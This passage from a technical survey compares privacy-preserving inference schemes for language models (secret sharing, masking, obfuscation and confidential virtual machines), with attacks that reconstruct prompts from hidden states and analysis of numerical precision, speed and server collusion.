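Communication per server falls as the group grows, but the total rises from 25 gigabytes with 11 servers to 44 gigabytes with 63 servers, of which 20 may collude. With 11 servers on the slow network and a threshold of 4, the older protocol that Zhang and colleagues improve on was faster than packing, at 604 seconds. With 63 servers, the older protocol ran out of memory. The tests used only 11 physical machines, so each one ran several servers in the larger groups.

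The older protocol also had a privacy leak in a step the servers use for comparisons. Messages between the servers can reveal the data even when the shares are perfectly secret. Zhang and colleagues replaced the leaking step in both systems before measuring them.

Wang and colleagues need less communication because they avoid comparisons in their activation functions. Excluding preparation, two servers took 62 seconds to run AlexNet on an ImageNet picture over a fast network and 113 seconds over a slow one, with 70 megabytes of traffic. The guarantee holds even if all servers but one collude and cheat, as long as a separate helper follows the protocol and does not collude with them.

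### Language models on two servers

Both systems in the next table use two servers, neither of which may learn the prompt from its own shares, and a dealer that prepares the random material. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, while Zhao and Fang keep them secret from the user, who acts as one of the two servers. Ma and colleagues compare their system with SIGMA, a 2024 system that also uses function secret sharing but has a separate hand-designed protocol for each nonlinear function.

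| Model and prompt length | System | Seconds | Gigabytes exchanged | Gigabytes of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | SIGMA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 18 |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Ma and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | SIGMA | 10.9 | not reported | 146 |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | Ma and colleagues | 8.9 | not reported | 134 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | SIGMA | 25.1 | 15.9 | 256 |
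| GPT-2, 1,024 tokens | Zhao and Fang, on top of SIGMA | 18.5 | 13.3 | 165 |
| Llama2-7B, 512 tokens | CrypTen | 429 | 702 | none |
| Llama2-7B, 512 tokens | Zhao and Fang, on top of CrypTen | 194 | 261 | none |

The two groups used different graphics processors, so only neighbouring rows for the same model are comparable. Zhao and Fang measured the time for one output token. Without any protection, Llama2-7B handles a 64-token prompt in less than a second.

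The times for SIGMA and for Ma and colleagues exclude the time to deliver the keys, which the servers can use only once. If each server receives half of the 134 gigabytes over its own 10-gigabit connection, delivery takes almost a minute, six times as long as the inference. The keys also grow faster than the prompt. For GPT-2 on SIGMA, they take up 14 gigabytes at 128 tokens and 256 gigabytes at 1,024.

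Inference also slows when the servers are farther apart. Ma and colleagues estimate that BERT-base would take 9.9 seconds instead of 1.1 if a round trip took 4 milliseconds and the connection carried 400 megabytes per second.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol for a client that wants to use an open model too large for its own device. The weights need no protection, and the client can outsource the work privately and check the result. Other researchers mask the prompt but keep the model's native arithmetic, which avoids converting to fixed point.

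### Do fixed-point methods lose much accuracy?

Researchers who propose real-valued schemes often argue that fixed-point sharing loses a lot of accuracy. Their evidence comes from multiplying large matrices and training simple models, where Soleymani and colleagues saw sums overflow, as did Ramamoorthy and Tang. In those schemes each server answers only once, so nobody can truncate between multiplications. The product of three numbers with 12 fractional bits each therefore has 36 fractional bits.

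The overflow observed in the experiments does not extend to systems whose servers communicate. These systems truncate after every multiplication, which keeps the number of fractional bits constant however deep the network is. With shares of only 32 bits, Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues matched the accuracy of floating-point inference for VGG-16 on ImageNet, a far larger task than those in the overflow experiments.

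Ma and colleagues compared fixed-point and floating-point accuracy in 13 tests of BERT and GPT models. Fixed point did better in eight, equally well in two and worse in three. The largest loss was 0.25 percentage points, which is one sentence pair in a test set of 408. One would expect such small differences in both directions if rounding occasionally changes a close decision.

There is less evidence for larger language models. Ma and colleagues report times for LLaMA models but no accuracy. Zhao and Fang report that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.55 to 5.58 for Llama2-7B and from 36.25 to 37.50 for GPT-2. Zhao and Fang do not say whether they ran these tests on shares, so the increases may reflect only the added tokens and the approximated functions.

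## Masking large language models at near-normal speed

Exact sharing slows a language model down mainly because the servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 avoid this, so the servers do little more than ordinary inference. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) splits the words of the prompt among several servers. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, which disguises the prompt and the model together. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, which adds masks inside a protected virtual machine. Gupta and colleagues use two servers that must not collude.

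| Design | What a server receives | What the client relies on | Evidence for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Unmasked data for some of the words | Servers do not pool their data | Tests against known attacks |
| Lin and colleagues | The whole prompt in a secret code, and a disguised model | The code stays secret | Tests, and a theorem with very weak numbers |
| Huang and colleagues | Masked data for all the words | The secure hardware works | A proof for a stronger mask than the one in use, and tests |
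| Gupta and colleagues | Masked data | The two servers do not collude | A cryptographic guarantee |

The first three designs assume honest-but-curious servers. The last also protects against servers that cheat.

### How hidden states reveal the prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. Every layer replaces this list with a new one, the token's hidden state, which also depends on the tokens before it. A hidden state looks nothing like text, and several research groups assumed that a client could safely show it to a server after shuffling its entries. *PermLLM* (2024) uses such shuffling for the nonlinear functions and generates a token in three seconds with a six-billion-parameter model. The paper calls the privacy loss "negligible", but names its non-standard security assumption as the main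 limitation.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that the assumption is wrong when the server knows the model's weights. The server tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the prompt, running each through the model, and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the state it observed. It then does the same for the second token, and so on. This works one token at a time because a hidden state in these models never depends on later tokens. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so recovering a 12-token prompt takes about three million short runs, whereas trying every possible prompt of that length would take about 10⁶⁵ runs. The attack recovered prompts almost perfectly from several models.

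The attack works only if different prompts lead to different hidden states, and Thomas and colleagues saw few collisions in practice. This is expected, because a few hundred thousand candidates are spread over a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026) also give the sparseness of the embedding space as a reason prompts are so easy to reconstruct.

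Shuffling changes only the order of the values, so an attacker can sort the observed state and every candidate state before comparing them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find which of the more than 10¹³'⁰⁰⁰ ways to shuffle 4,096 entries was used. If the server sees (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and the candidates are (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.8, −0.4), only the first has the same values. Thomas and colleagues extended their attack to shuffled states and broke three published schemes, including *PermLLM*.

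Light noise fails because the attacker can combine evidence from all the entries. Suppose the states of two candidate tokens differ by δ in each of 4,096 entries, so the distance between them is 64δ. If the client adds independent Gaussian noise to each entry with a standard deviation of 5δ, five times the difference it is meant to hide, the wrong candidate is closer to the noisy state with probability Φ(−6.4), or about 8·10⁻¹¹. Even with 256,000 candidates, the attacker makes a mistake at most about once in 50,000 tokens.

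Adding more noise makes the tokens harder for an attacker to recover, but it also makes the model less accurate. If nobody removes the noise, the tokens must stay recognisable to the model, and an attacker with the same weights can usually recognise them too. Lin and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One earlier method, which they had to re-implement, reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82% to 30%, and a trained attack still recovered 99% of the tokens. Secret sharing avoids this conflict because the client subtracts the mask later, so the mask can be far larger than the data.

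### Splitting the tokens among servers

Cascade leaves the hidden states unmasked but gives each server the states of only some tokens. Most steps in a language model process each token separately, so a server can do them alone. Attention combines tokens, so the servers must exchange some intermediate results. The servers use the model's normal arithmetic throughout, and nonlinear functions cause no difficulty. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade is up to 100 times faster than secure multiparty computation and needs less than 1/150 of the communication.

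The protection comes from the gaps between a server's tokens. Suppose a server receives the third, fifth and tenth hidden states of a 12-token prompt. It has to try every combination of three tokens to match the third state, then find two more tokens at once to match the fifth, and five more at once to match the tenth. No state it holds depends on the last two tokens, so it can only guess them from the context.

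| Tokens to find at once | Combinations with 256,000 candidates each | Combinations with 1,000 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6.6·10¹⁰ | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1.7·10¹⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 1.1·10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ |

Gaps of three or more may be less safe than the middle column suggests, because text is predictable. An attacker could use another language model to pick the 1,000 most likely tokens for each position. The search would fail whenever the true token was not among them, but the last column shows how much smaller the search would be. A server that receives its tokens' embeddings before the first layer can also look those tokens up directly, which leaves one fewer token to find in each gap.

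Wide gaps require many servers. If each server holds every fifth token, the client needs at least five servers, and two that collude can narrow each other's gaps. Thomas and colleagues therefore claim security against their search only for certain ways of dividing the tokens. Cascade also withstood attacks that train a network to turn hidden states back into text. Neither result rules out a better attack, and the design has no cryptographic guarantee.

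### A secret code for tokens and weights

AloePri needs only one server. The client secretly renumbers an open model's vocabulary and reorders the model's input and output tables to match. If this code replaces "Spain" with "kettle", the disguised model treats "kettle" as the original treats "Spain". The client uploads the disguised model once, then sends prompts in code. The server runs the model with standard software and answers in the same code.

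The server could undo the reordering of the tables by comparing them with the public ones, so the client also multiplies the weights by secret key matrices that cancel between layers. In simplified form, a hidden state x becomes xP and the next weight matrix W becomes QW, where PQ is the identity matrix, so the product is still xW. The client also shuffles the attention heads and the neurons, and rescales the neurons.

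An attacker can also cancel the key matrices by multiplying the disguised input table by the disguised output table. The product has one entry for each pair of tokens, and without further protection it would differ from its public counterpart only in the order of its rows and columns. The client therefore adds Gaussian noise to both tables, and this noise does not cancel. The recommended noise is as large as the weights in the input table and a fifth as large in the output table. When Lin and colleagues halved the noise in the input table, an attack that sorts and matches weights recovered more than 30% of the tokens.

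With the recommended settings, the same attack gave the following results. The accuracy column shows the largest fall in any of five standard tests.

| Model | Parameters | Largest fall in accuracy (points) | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 671 billion | 2.9 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 3.4 | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 3.1 | 25.1% | 1.6% |
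| Qwen3-MoE | 30 billion | 7.3 | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 5.6 | 2.6% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues summarise the DeepSeek results as an accuracy loss of 0 to 3.5% with under 5% of tokens recovered. These figures are not typical of every model. The same attack recovered a quarter of the tokens from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, though few of the names, addresses and other personal details. The DeepSeek recovery figure comes from this attack alone. Four other attacks, tested on Qwen2.5, were less effective than this one and recovered at most 6% of the tokens.

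On DeepSeek, masking increased the time to produce the first token from 166 to 172 milliseconds, and the time for each later token from 19.1 to 19.6 milliseconds. Preparing the disguised model took the client eight hours on a 96-core machine. The server must also store a separate copy of the model for each client, and it cannot batch prompts from different clients.

A fixed code preserves how often each token occurs. When Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the distribution of the client's texts, the correct token was among the attacker's 100 best guesses in 16.5% of cases. An attacker who knows an actual prompt would do much better. For example, if a client starts every prompt with the same published instructions, the server can learn the code for every token in them and recognize those tokens in all the client's other prompts. The client can change the code only by preparing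 and uploading a new model.

Lin and colleagues also prove a theorem based on a variant of differential privacy. Here ε limits how much the server's view can change when the client swaps two vocabulary entries throughout a prompt. Without a further step that replaces some tokens at random, the theorem gives

ε = (n − 1)·ε₂,

where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ depends on the noise in the tables. According to their formula, ε₂ is at least about 20n even if the noise in both tables is as large as the weights. This is because the squared singular values of a table with n rows average at least n times the variance of its entries. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ε is therefore at least 2·10¹¹, while a meaningful guarantee would need a value around 1. If the client does replace tokens at random and achieves ε = 1 that way, the theorem credits AloePri with lowering it by about a trillionth.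 The case for AloePri's privacy therefore rests on the attack tests.

Recent attacks on related schemes, which disguise a company's fine-tuned weights on the user's hardware, are a reason for caution. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a hidden permutation without any queries, by comparing the disguised weights with the public model they came from. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes another that made an attacker 1.45 times as successful as an attacker with no access to the weights, compared with 1.46 times for full access. Neither paper reports an attack on AloePri, which uses different transformations, but AloePri's server can make the same comparison with public weights.

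In AloePri, too, privacy conflicts with precision. The main part of each key matrix is an orthogonal matrix plus λ times a random Gaussian one, and a larger λ disguises more. At λ = 3, ten times the recommended value, accuracy collapsed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overflow, but rounding is a likelier cause. Bfloat16 has practically the same range as the 32-bit format, where they report no such collapse, but it has only eight significant bits. The condition number of the main part of the key matrix also rises from at most about 4 at λ = 0.3 to the thousands at λ = 3.

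### Masks inside a protected virtual machine

Talaria is meant for a cloud company that wants to keep its weights secret from clients. It uses a confidential virtual machine, which runs on the company's hardware but has encrypted memory that the company cannot read. Before sending a prompt, the client can remotely check which software the machine runs. The machine computes attention and the nonlinear functions, while ordinary graphics processors multiply by the weights W. The machine sends the processors E + M, where E contains the hidden states and M is a random mask, receives (E + M)W, and subtracts MW to get EW.

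Computing MW directly would take as much work as computing EW, and the virtual machine is not allowed to see W, so it prepares a pool in advance. It sends the processors a public random matrix with m rows and receives the product of that matrix with W. For each new token, it mixes the rows of the public matrix in secret random proportions to make the mask, and mixes the rows of the product in the same proportions to get MW. If the hidden states have d entries, m must be smaller than d, because otherwise a client could use the pool to solve for W. By default, m is half of d.

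The security argument assumes a different mask. Huang and colleagues treat the hidden states as integers modulo a power of two and the mask as uniform over all possible values. They then state that "all results extend to reals via standard discretization arguments". This is not true of perfect hiding, since no mask on the real line can provide it. Their own analysis of real-valued masks shows the difference. If each entry of the mask is uniform between −λ/2 and λ/2, where λ is now the width of the mask, the distinguishing advantage is positive for every finite λ, and they bound it by

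(sum of the absolute differences between the two states) / λ.

For two states that differ by 1 in each of 4,096 entries, this bound falls to 0.001 only when λ reaches about four million. Most entries of the mask are then larger than 500,000. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are thousands apart, so the virtual machine would erase the hidden state by adding the mask. The 32-bit format would keep only three or four binary places of the hidden state.

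Discretization does give perfect hiding if the processors also compute with integers modulo a fixed number. But they would be running a quantized model, which may give different answers from the original. Huang and colleagues report that Talaria's responses were identical to the original model's in every comparison. Floating-point computation can produce identical responses if the rounding errors are too small to change any token, but masks in floating point leak information. Huang and colleagues do not report the λ they used, so the size of this leak is unknown.

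The pool causes a more serious leak, which affects integers as well as real numbers. Suppose hidden states have two entries and the public matrix has the single row (1, 2), so the mask is always a multiple of (1, 2). If the state is (3, 5) and the multiplier is 1,000, the server receives (1,003, 2,005). Twice the first entry minus the second is 1, the same as for the unmasked state, whatever the multiplier. When m is half of d, the server can find d/2 independent combinations of the entries that the mask does not affect.

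In an appendix, Huang and colleagues say that the mask must cover the whole space to prevent this leak. They acknowledge that the deployed mask does not do so, and describe this as a trade-off for protecting the weights. To measure the effect, they ran a trained attack on only the part of the hidden states the mask does not cover.

| m as a share of d | Directions without a mask | Tokens recovered |
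|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5.4% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 6.4% |
| No protection | 100% | 96.9% |

The last 1% of directions probably doesn't hold most of the information. The attack probably worked poorly on the altered data, and a simpler one should work much better. The first layer's input depends only on the token, and the company knows its own model, so it can calculate the unmasked combinations for every token in the vocabulary and find the token whose combinations match. With 4,096 entries and the default pool, the company gets 2,048 numbers to compare for each token, exact apart from rounding. This should identify nearly every token of the prompt and the response.

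Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it uses the same mask for all the layers of a step. Anyone who subtracts one layer's masked input from another's removes the mask entirely. The appendix calls for independent public matrices for the different weights, which would prevent this simple subtraction.

With open weights, the main leak would be easy to close because the pool could have d independent rows. Talaria would still depend on the secure hardware, and Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The pool also takes up memory. For a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters and 256 tokens of context, the virtual machine needs 8.3 gigabytes, compared with 16.2 for running the whole model inside it.

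### Exact masks for open models

Gupta and colleagues use a second server to get the product of the weights and the mask. Their protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the earlier two-server system, and lets a client use Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters while storing 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. Even if the servers break the protocol's rules, neither learns anything about the prompt unless they collude. The client checks the answer using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

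The masks in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) are almost certainly integers modulo a fixed number, because floating-point masks could not meet its guarantee that neither server learns anything. The check on the answer also suggests integers, since *Maverick* describes it as using operations in a mathematical group. An equation in a group either holds exactly or fails, so ordinary rounding errors would make correct answers fail the check.

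The servers do no extra work because the weights are open and, according to Merbaum and colleagues, the protocol delegates matrix-vector products. In the simplest such protocol, one server multiplies x + r by W, the other multiplies the mask r by W, and the client subtracts the second product from the first. A server handles a masked vector like any other input, so the multiplication takes no more computation than usual. The client needs two servers instead of one, but the servers don't have to run a protocol with each other for every nonlinear function, as they do in SIGMA.

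Merbaum and colleagues need only a single server because they choose masks whose products with W take little computation. Each mask is a random combination of a few columns of a public matrix G. Anyone can compute WG in advance, so the client gets the mask's product with W by adding up a few columns of WG. This resembles Talaria's pool, but G has more columns than the hidden state has entries, so the masks are not confined to part of the space. The masks are not perfectly uniform, so privacy depends on a standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can efficiently tell such sparse combinations from random vectors. They also found that one version of an earlier scheme with reusable masks, *Slalom at the Carnival*, can leak linear information about the input, as Talaria does.

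The client has to store more numbers than the model has weights, because WG is larger than W. Merbaum and colleagues call this storage a key bottleneck. Their private mode also needs one exchange with the server for each matrix product. They therefore intend it mainly for data centres, where a trusted processor can pass work to untrusted ones nearby. On a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, the trusted processor spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each generated token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

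The server does all its arithmetic in a 31-bit finite field. A sum of 4,096 products leaves about 18 bits for each product, for example 7 for the weight and 11 for the input, plus their signs. This is enough because the client converts each result back to floating point and rescales it before the next product. Merbaum and colleagues found that rounding to this precision changed perplexity by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters.

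## What the trade-off costs for a model of deployed size

LLaMA-7B, which *PUMA* ran on three servers, has 32 layers with about 202 million weights each, and its hidden states have 4,096 entries. If the servers only multiply by weight matrices and the client does everything else, the client must make fresh shares four times per layer, or 128 times per token. In each layer it shares three vectors of 4,096 numbers and one of 11,008. The client also computes attention, which takes at most 4% of the layer's multiplications for a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

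The leakage and accuracy figures below are estimates calculated from the published bounds for Shamir's scheme with Gaussian noise, not measurements on a running model.

### One layer in three number formats

With one curious server and noise cut off at ten standard deviations, the bound of Soleymani and colleagues limits the error to

(10ρ + 1)^D · 2^(−v)

times the largest value the result can take. Here ρ is the noise ratio and v is the number of precision bits, which is 7 for bfloat16, 23 for float32 and 52 for float64. The degree D is 1 with open weights and 2 with private weights. The third column of the table gives the largest noise ratio that keeps this bound at 1%.

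| Format | Weights | Noise ratio, one rounding | Server's advantage for one number | Noise ratio, worst case for a sum of 4,096 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | open | 0.028 | 1 | none |
| bfloat16 | private | 0.013 | 1 | none |
| float32 | open | 8,400 | 0.00013 | 4 |
| float32 | private | 29 | 0.039 | 0.5 |
| float64 | open | 4.5·10¹² | 2.5·10⁻¹³ | 2.2·10⁹ |
| float64 | private | 670,000 | 1.7·10⁻⁶ | 15,000 |

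The preprint's version of the bound has an extra factor of √(t + 1) but uses half the rounding unit. For float32, it gives 11,900 and 34 instead of 8,400 and 29, which changes nothing important. In bfloat16, the noise would have to be much smaller than the data, so it would not hide the data.

The last column includes rounding error in the servers' sums, which the theorem omits. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) quote the standard worst-case bound in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. Adding k numbers produces an error of at most (k − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For a sum of 4,096 products, this bound allows a loss of more than three decimal digits of precision, so float32 guarantees almost no privacy at 1% error.

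Actual errors are much smaller, because rounding errors have random signs and partly cancel. If a server adds 4,096 products of random sign one after another, the typical error is about 19u times the typical size of the sum. If a typical error of 1% is acceptable, the noise in float32 can be about 8,700 times as large as a typical data value with open weights, and 93 times with private weights. In float64, it can be 4.7·10¹² times as large with open weights and 2.2 million times with private weights. In bfloat16, it can be only about 6 times as large with open weights and 2 times with private weights, even if the processor adds the products in float32.

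These ratios compare the noise with typical values, whereas the table compares it with the largest value. The difference matters in language models, which Zhao and Fang found produce extreme values at full stops and line breaks. If the largest entry is 100 times the typical one, noise 8,400 times the largest entry is 840,000 times the typical one. The typical float32 error is then 96% of a typical output, although the bound is still 1%. The client can avoid this by matching the noise to the typical values, but this hides the extreme entries less well.

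### From one number to a whole prompt

The advantage of 0.00013 is for a single number, but a server receives 4,096 numbers for the first matrix product of each token and about 745,000 per token over all the layers. If the noise is independent, the evidence grows with the square root of the count. The next table shows how well one server can tell apart two inputs that differ by the full range in every position, given the noise ratios from the third column above.

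| What the server has received | float32, open | float32, private | float64, open | float64, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.00013 | 0.039 | 2.5·10⁻¹³ | 1.7·10⁻⁶ |
| One token, one product | 0.0086 | 0.998 | 1.6·10⁻¹¹ | 0.00011 |
| 1,000 tokens, one product | 0.27 | 1 | 5·10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 tokens, all 32 layers | over 0.9999 | 1 | 7·10⁻⁹ | 0.046 |

To keep the advantage for the whole prompt at 0.001, the client would need a noise ratio of about 31 million. Float64 with open weights allows this even in the worst case for long sums, but no other combination does.

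Real prompts don't differ by the full range in every position, so a more realistic comparison uses two unrelated prompts whose hidden states are independent and of typical size. With open weights, float32 and noise 8,700 times the typical value, a server that knows both candidates can still pick the right one about 99% of the time after seeing all the layers. A company could use this test to check whether a customer had submitted a particular document.

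The same server could not read an unknown prompt, because it could tell apart two candidates for a single token little better than by guessing. At a noise ratio of 8,400, the mutual-information bound also limits the leakage to about 15 bits over all the layers, whereas 1,000 tokens of ordinary text contain roughly 2,500 bits, based on the perplexity of 5.55 that Zhao and Fang report for Llama2-7B.

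With private weights in float32, the bound is only 0.0017 bits per number, but this adds up to 7,100 bits for the first matrix product alone, almost three times the information in the text. A per-number figure is misleading for prompts because the numbers are not separate secrets. All 745,000 numbers for a token are determined by that token and the ones before it, so each number is further noisy evidence about which token in the vocabulary was used.

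The token-by-token search of Thomas and colleagues exploits this. With noise 93 times the typical value and independent states for different tokens, the combined information from all the layers would be enough to identify nearly every token among 256,000 candidates. A server that holds only a share of the model's weights cannot run the search directly, so protecting the prompt depends partly on protecting the weights.

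### Sharing the same data again

A client can weaken that protection by making new shares of its private weights for every query. A server then receives the same weight with fresh noise each time, and averaging q of these shares reduces the noise by a factor of √q. At a noise ratio of 29, the remaining noise is as large as the largest weight after about 830 queries and a tenth as large after 83,000. In float64, at a ratio of 670,000, it would take 450 billion queries to reduce the noise to the size of the largest weight.

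The weights stay the same during inference, unlike in Soleymani and colleagues' training experiments, where the model changes at each iteration. If the client shared the same weights repeatedly with fresh noise, averaging the shares would be an easy way to reduce that noise. The client should therefore share the weights only once and use fresh noise only for the inputs.

Prompts can also repeat, because many applications put the same instructions before every user's question. These instructions produce the same hidden states each time. With open weights and float32 noise 8,700 times the typical value, a server could read the repeated tokens after about 6,000 queries. The client can prevent this by storing the results for the fixed text or by resending the same shares.

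### How much numerical error a language model tolerates

If each of the 128 successive matrix products added an independent error of 1%, and later operations did not change the size of that error, the final error would be about 11%. Keeping the final error at 1% would require reducing the noise by a factor of 11 with open weights and 3.4 with private weights. The effect on the model's answers depends on how robust the model is.

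The spread of low-precision formats suggests that language models can work well despite quite large errors. In its June 2026 datasheet for the Rubin processors, NVIDIA lists 4-bit floating point first among the inference speeds and says that the format preserves accuracy. A 4-bit floating-point number has only one binary digit after the leading 1, so a single rounding can change it by 20% or more. Groups of numbers share scaling factors that keep them within the format's narrow range.

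Evidence also comes from CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption that computes approximately on real numbers. In *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) found that approximating an unmodified model's functions with CKKS keeps accuracy high on standard tasks, from the very small BERT-Tiny up to Llama-3-8B. Merbaum and colleagues likewise saw almost no change in perplexity with their 31-bit integers.

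Neither kind of evidence gives a limit for the error caused by masking. Rounding to a low-precision format produces an error roughly proportional to each number or to the largest in a small group. The error left after subtracting a large mask is about the same size in every entry, so it can erase the small entries. It also changes with every query, whereas developers can test a particular set of rounded weights before releasing them. A direct test would add Gaussian errors of different sizes after each matrix product of an open model and measure the perplexity.

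Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of nine commercial providers serving Llama models in 2024. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the distribution of answers differed detectably from that of the original weights. The audit method works whether the cause is lower precision or another change. A client that wants exactly the original model's behaviour therefore needs a stricter test than benchmark accuracy.

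### Float64 on current accelerators

Float64 has enough digits for real-valued sharing, but chip designers have focused mostly on much shorter formats. Uchino and colleagues compiled the peak speeds of three recent NVIDIA processors, in trillions of operations per second.

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
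| 8-bit integers | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |
| bfloat16 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| float32 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| float64 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |

Bfloat16 arithmetic is about 60 times as fast as float64 on the B200, 1,900 times as fast on the B300 and 120 times as fast on Rubin. The matrix products for a 1,000-token prompt on LLaMA-7B require about 1.3·10¹³ operations. At peak speed, they take 6 milliseconds in bfloat16 and 0.35 seconds in float64 on a B200, and 11 seconds in float64 on a B300.

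The difference is smaller when a server generates one token at a time for one client. Reading the weights from memory in bfloat16 takes a B200 about 1.7 milliseconds per token, longer than the 0.35 milliseconds for the float64 arithmetic. But commercial services process requests in batches and read the weights once per batch, so the slower float64 arithmetic matters again.

Processors can also emulate float64 with their faster low-precision units. NVIDIA lists 200 trillion operations per second for emulated float64 matrix products on Rubin, six times the native speed. Its product page describes a 72-processor Rubin system as available now. For older processors, *EmuGEMM* (2026) reports a peak speed for 8-bit integers of up to 112 times that of float64, which is why emulation can be faster. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) projects, from a performance model rather than a timed program, that emulation would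 also be faster than the GB300's native float64 units for all but small matrices.

One method of emulating float64 undermines the main argument for real-valued shares. The Ozaki-II scheme, which Uchino and colleagues extend, scales real numbers to integers and takes their remainders modulo several small numbers, such as 256, 255 and 253. The processor multiplies each set of remainders exactly with 8-bit units and then combines the results. Emulating float64 this way takes at least 14 integer matrix products. A server that uses this scheme to process real-valued shares is therefore already doing modular arithmetic, in which a uniform mask would hide the data perfectly.

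The client could instead send masked remainders directly. A uniform mask modulo the product of the small moduli is the same as an independent uniform mask modulo each of them. Six moduli give a range of almost 2⁴⁸, more than the 2⁴³ required for a sum of 4,096 products with 12 binary places and values below 8. The server then needs six 8-bit matrix products instead of 14. On processors with few integer units, the method of Uchino and colleagues uses 8-bit floating point, with three matrix products per modulus. Five moduli would be enough, so the server would need 15 products instead of at least 36 for float64.

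The advantage is even greater with private weights. The six largest primes below 256 are 251, 241, 239, 233, 229 and 227, and their product is about 2⁴⁷. A client could use Shamir's scheme modulo each prime with three servers and get the exact product of the rounded matrices without leaking anything to any single server. The noise ratio of 29 is therefore a limit of float32 shares rather than of private weights. These counts leave out the time for taking remainders and combining results, and extreme values may need another modulus or two.

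### Who runs the second server

All these calculations assume that the servers don't pool their shares. With t = 1, two colluding servers can subtract the noise and read every hidden state, whatever the noise ratio. The client can't detect this, because the servers return the same answers either way.

In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) describe finding an independent organisation to run the second server as the hardest barrier to deployment. In their service, Divvi Up, the non-profit ISRG runs one server and the customer runs the other, and the two servers add up secret-shared usage statistics for Mozilla Firefox, among others. The service has operated for more than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports. This shows that non-collusion can work as a business arrangement, but the servers only compute sums, counts and histograms on ordinary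 cloud machines. An operator for a language model would need accelerators that hold the entire model.

Independent organisations sometimes run such hardware for one another. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* describes World's system for comparing iris scans. The company Nethermind and three universities in Germany, South Korea and the United States operate it, and World's own organisations run none of the machines. Each operator's node has eight H100 processors, and the system makes 50 million comparisons per second. World chose the operators, so users still have to trust that choice.

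Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flock* that an application provider who sets up machines with several cloud companies still controls them all, so the clouds together form a single point of attack. In their system, each user's software opens the cloud accounts and starts the servers. Across five cryptographic functions, their system took on average 1.05 times as long as a conventional arrangement and cost between 0.68 and 2.27 times as much in cloud fees.

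Flock works when each computation uses only public data and data that belongs to one user. Inference with an open model meets this condition because the weights are public and the prompt belongs to the user, but inference with a company's secret model does not, because the company owns the weights. Kaviani and colleagues tested tasks such as recovering keys and signing transactions, using small programs that start on demand and stop when they finish. Loading 13 gigabytes of weights for every prompt would be much slower than starting these programs, so users would probably have to share servers that keep the model in memory. Someone would have to operate those servers, and users would have to trust that the operators were independent.

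### Accuracy beside the other limits

Recent surveys and system papers mostly attribute the difficulty of private inference to problems other than accuracy. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) names many rounds of communication and the assumption of non-collusion as the two main drawbacks of multi-party computation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) lists communication volume and online interaction as the main drawbacks of deploying it. Both papers propose homomorphic encryption instead, so emphasising these problems helps their case. But De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who study multi-party protocols, also attribute the protocols' limited use to high overhead, along with a lack of guidance on which one to choose.

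*SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, computation and communication as three quantities that designers trade against one another. The systems it compares usually give up accuracy for speed, whereas real-valued sharing gives it up for privacy.

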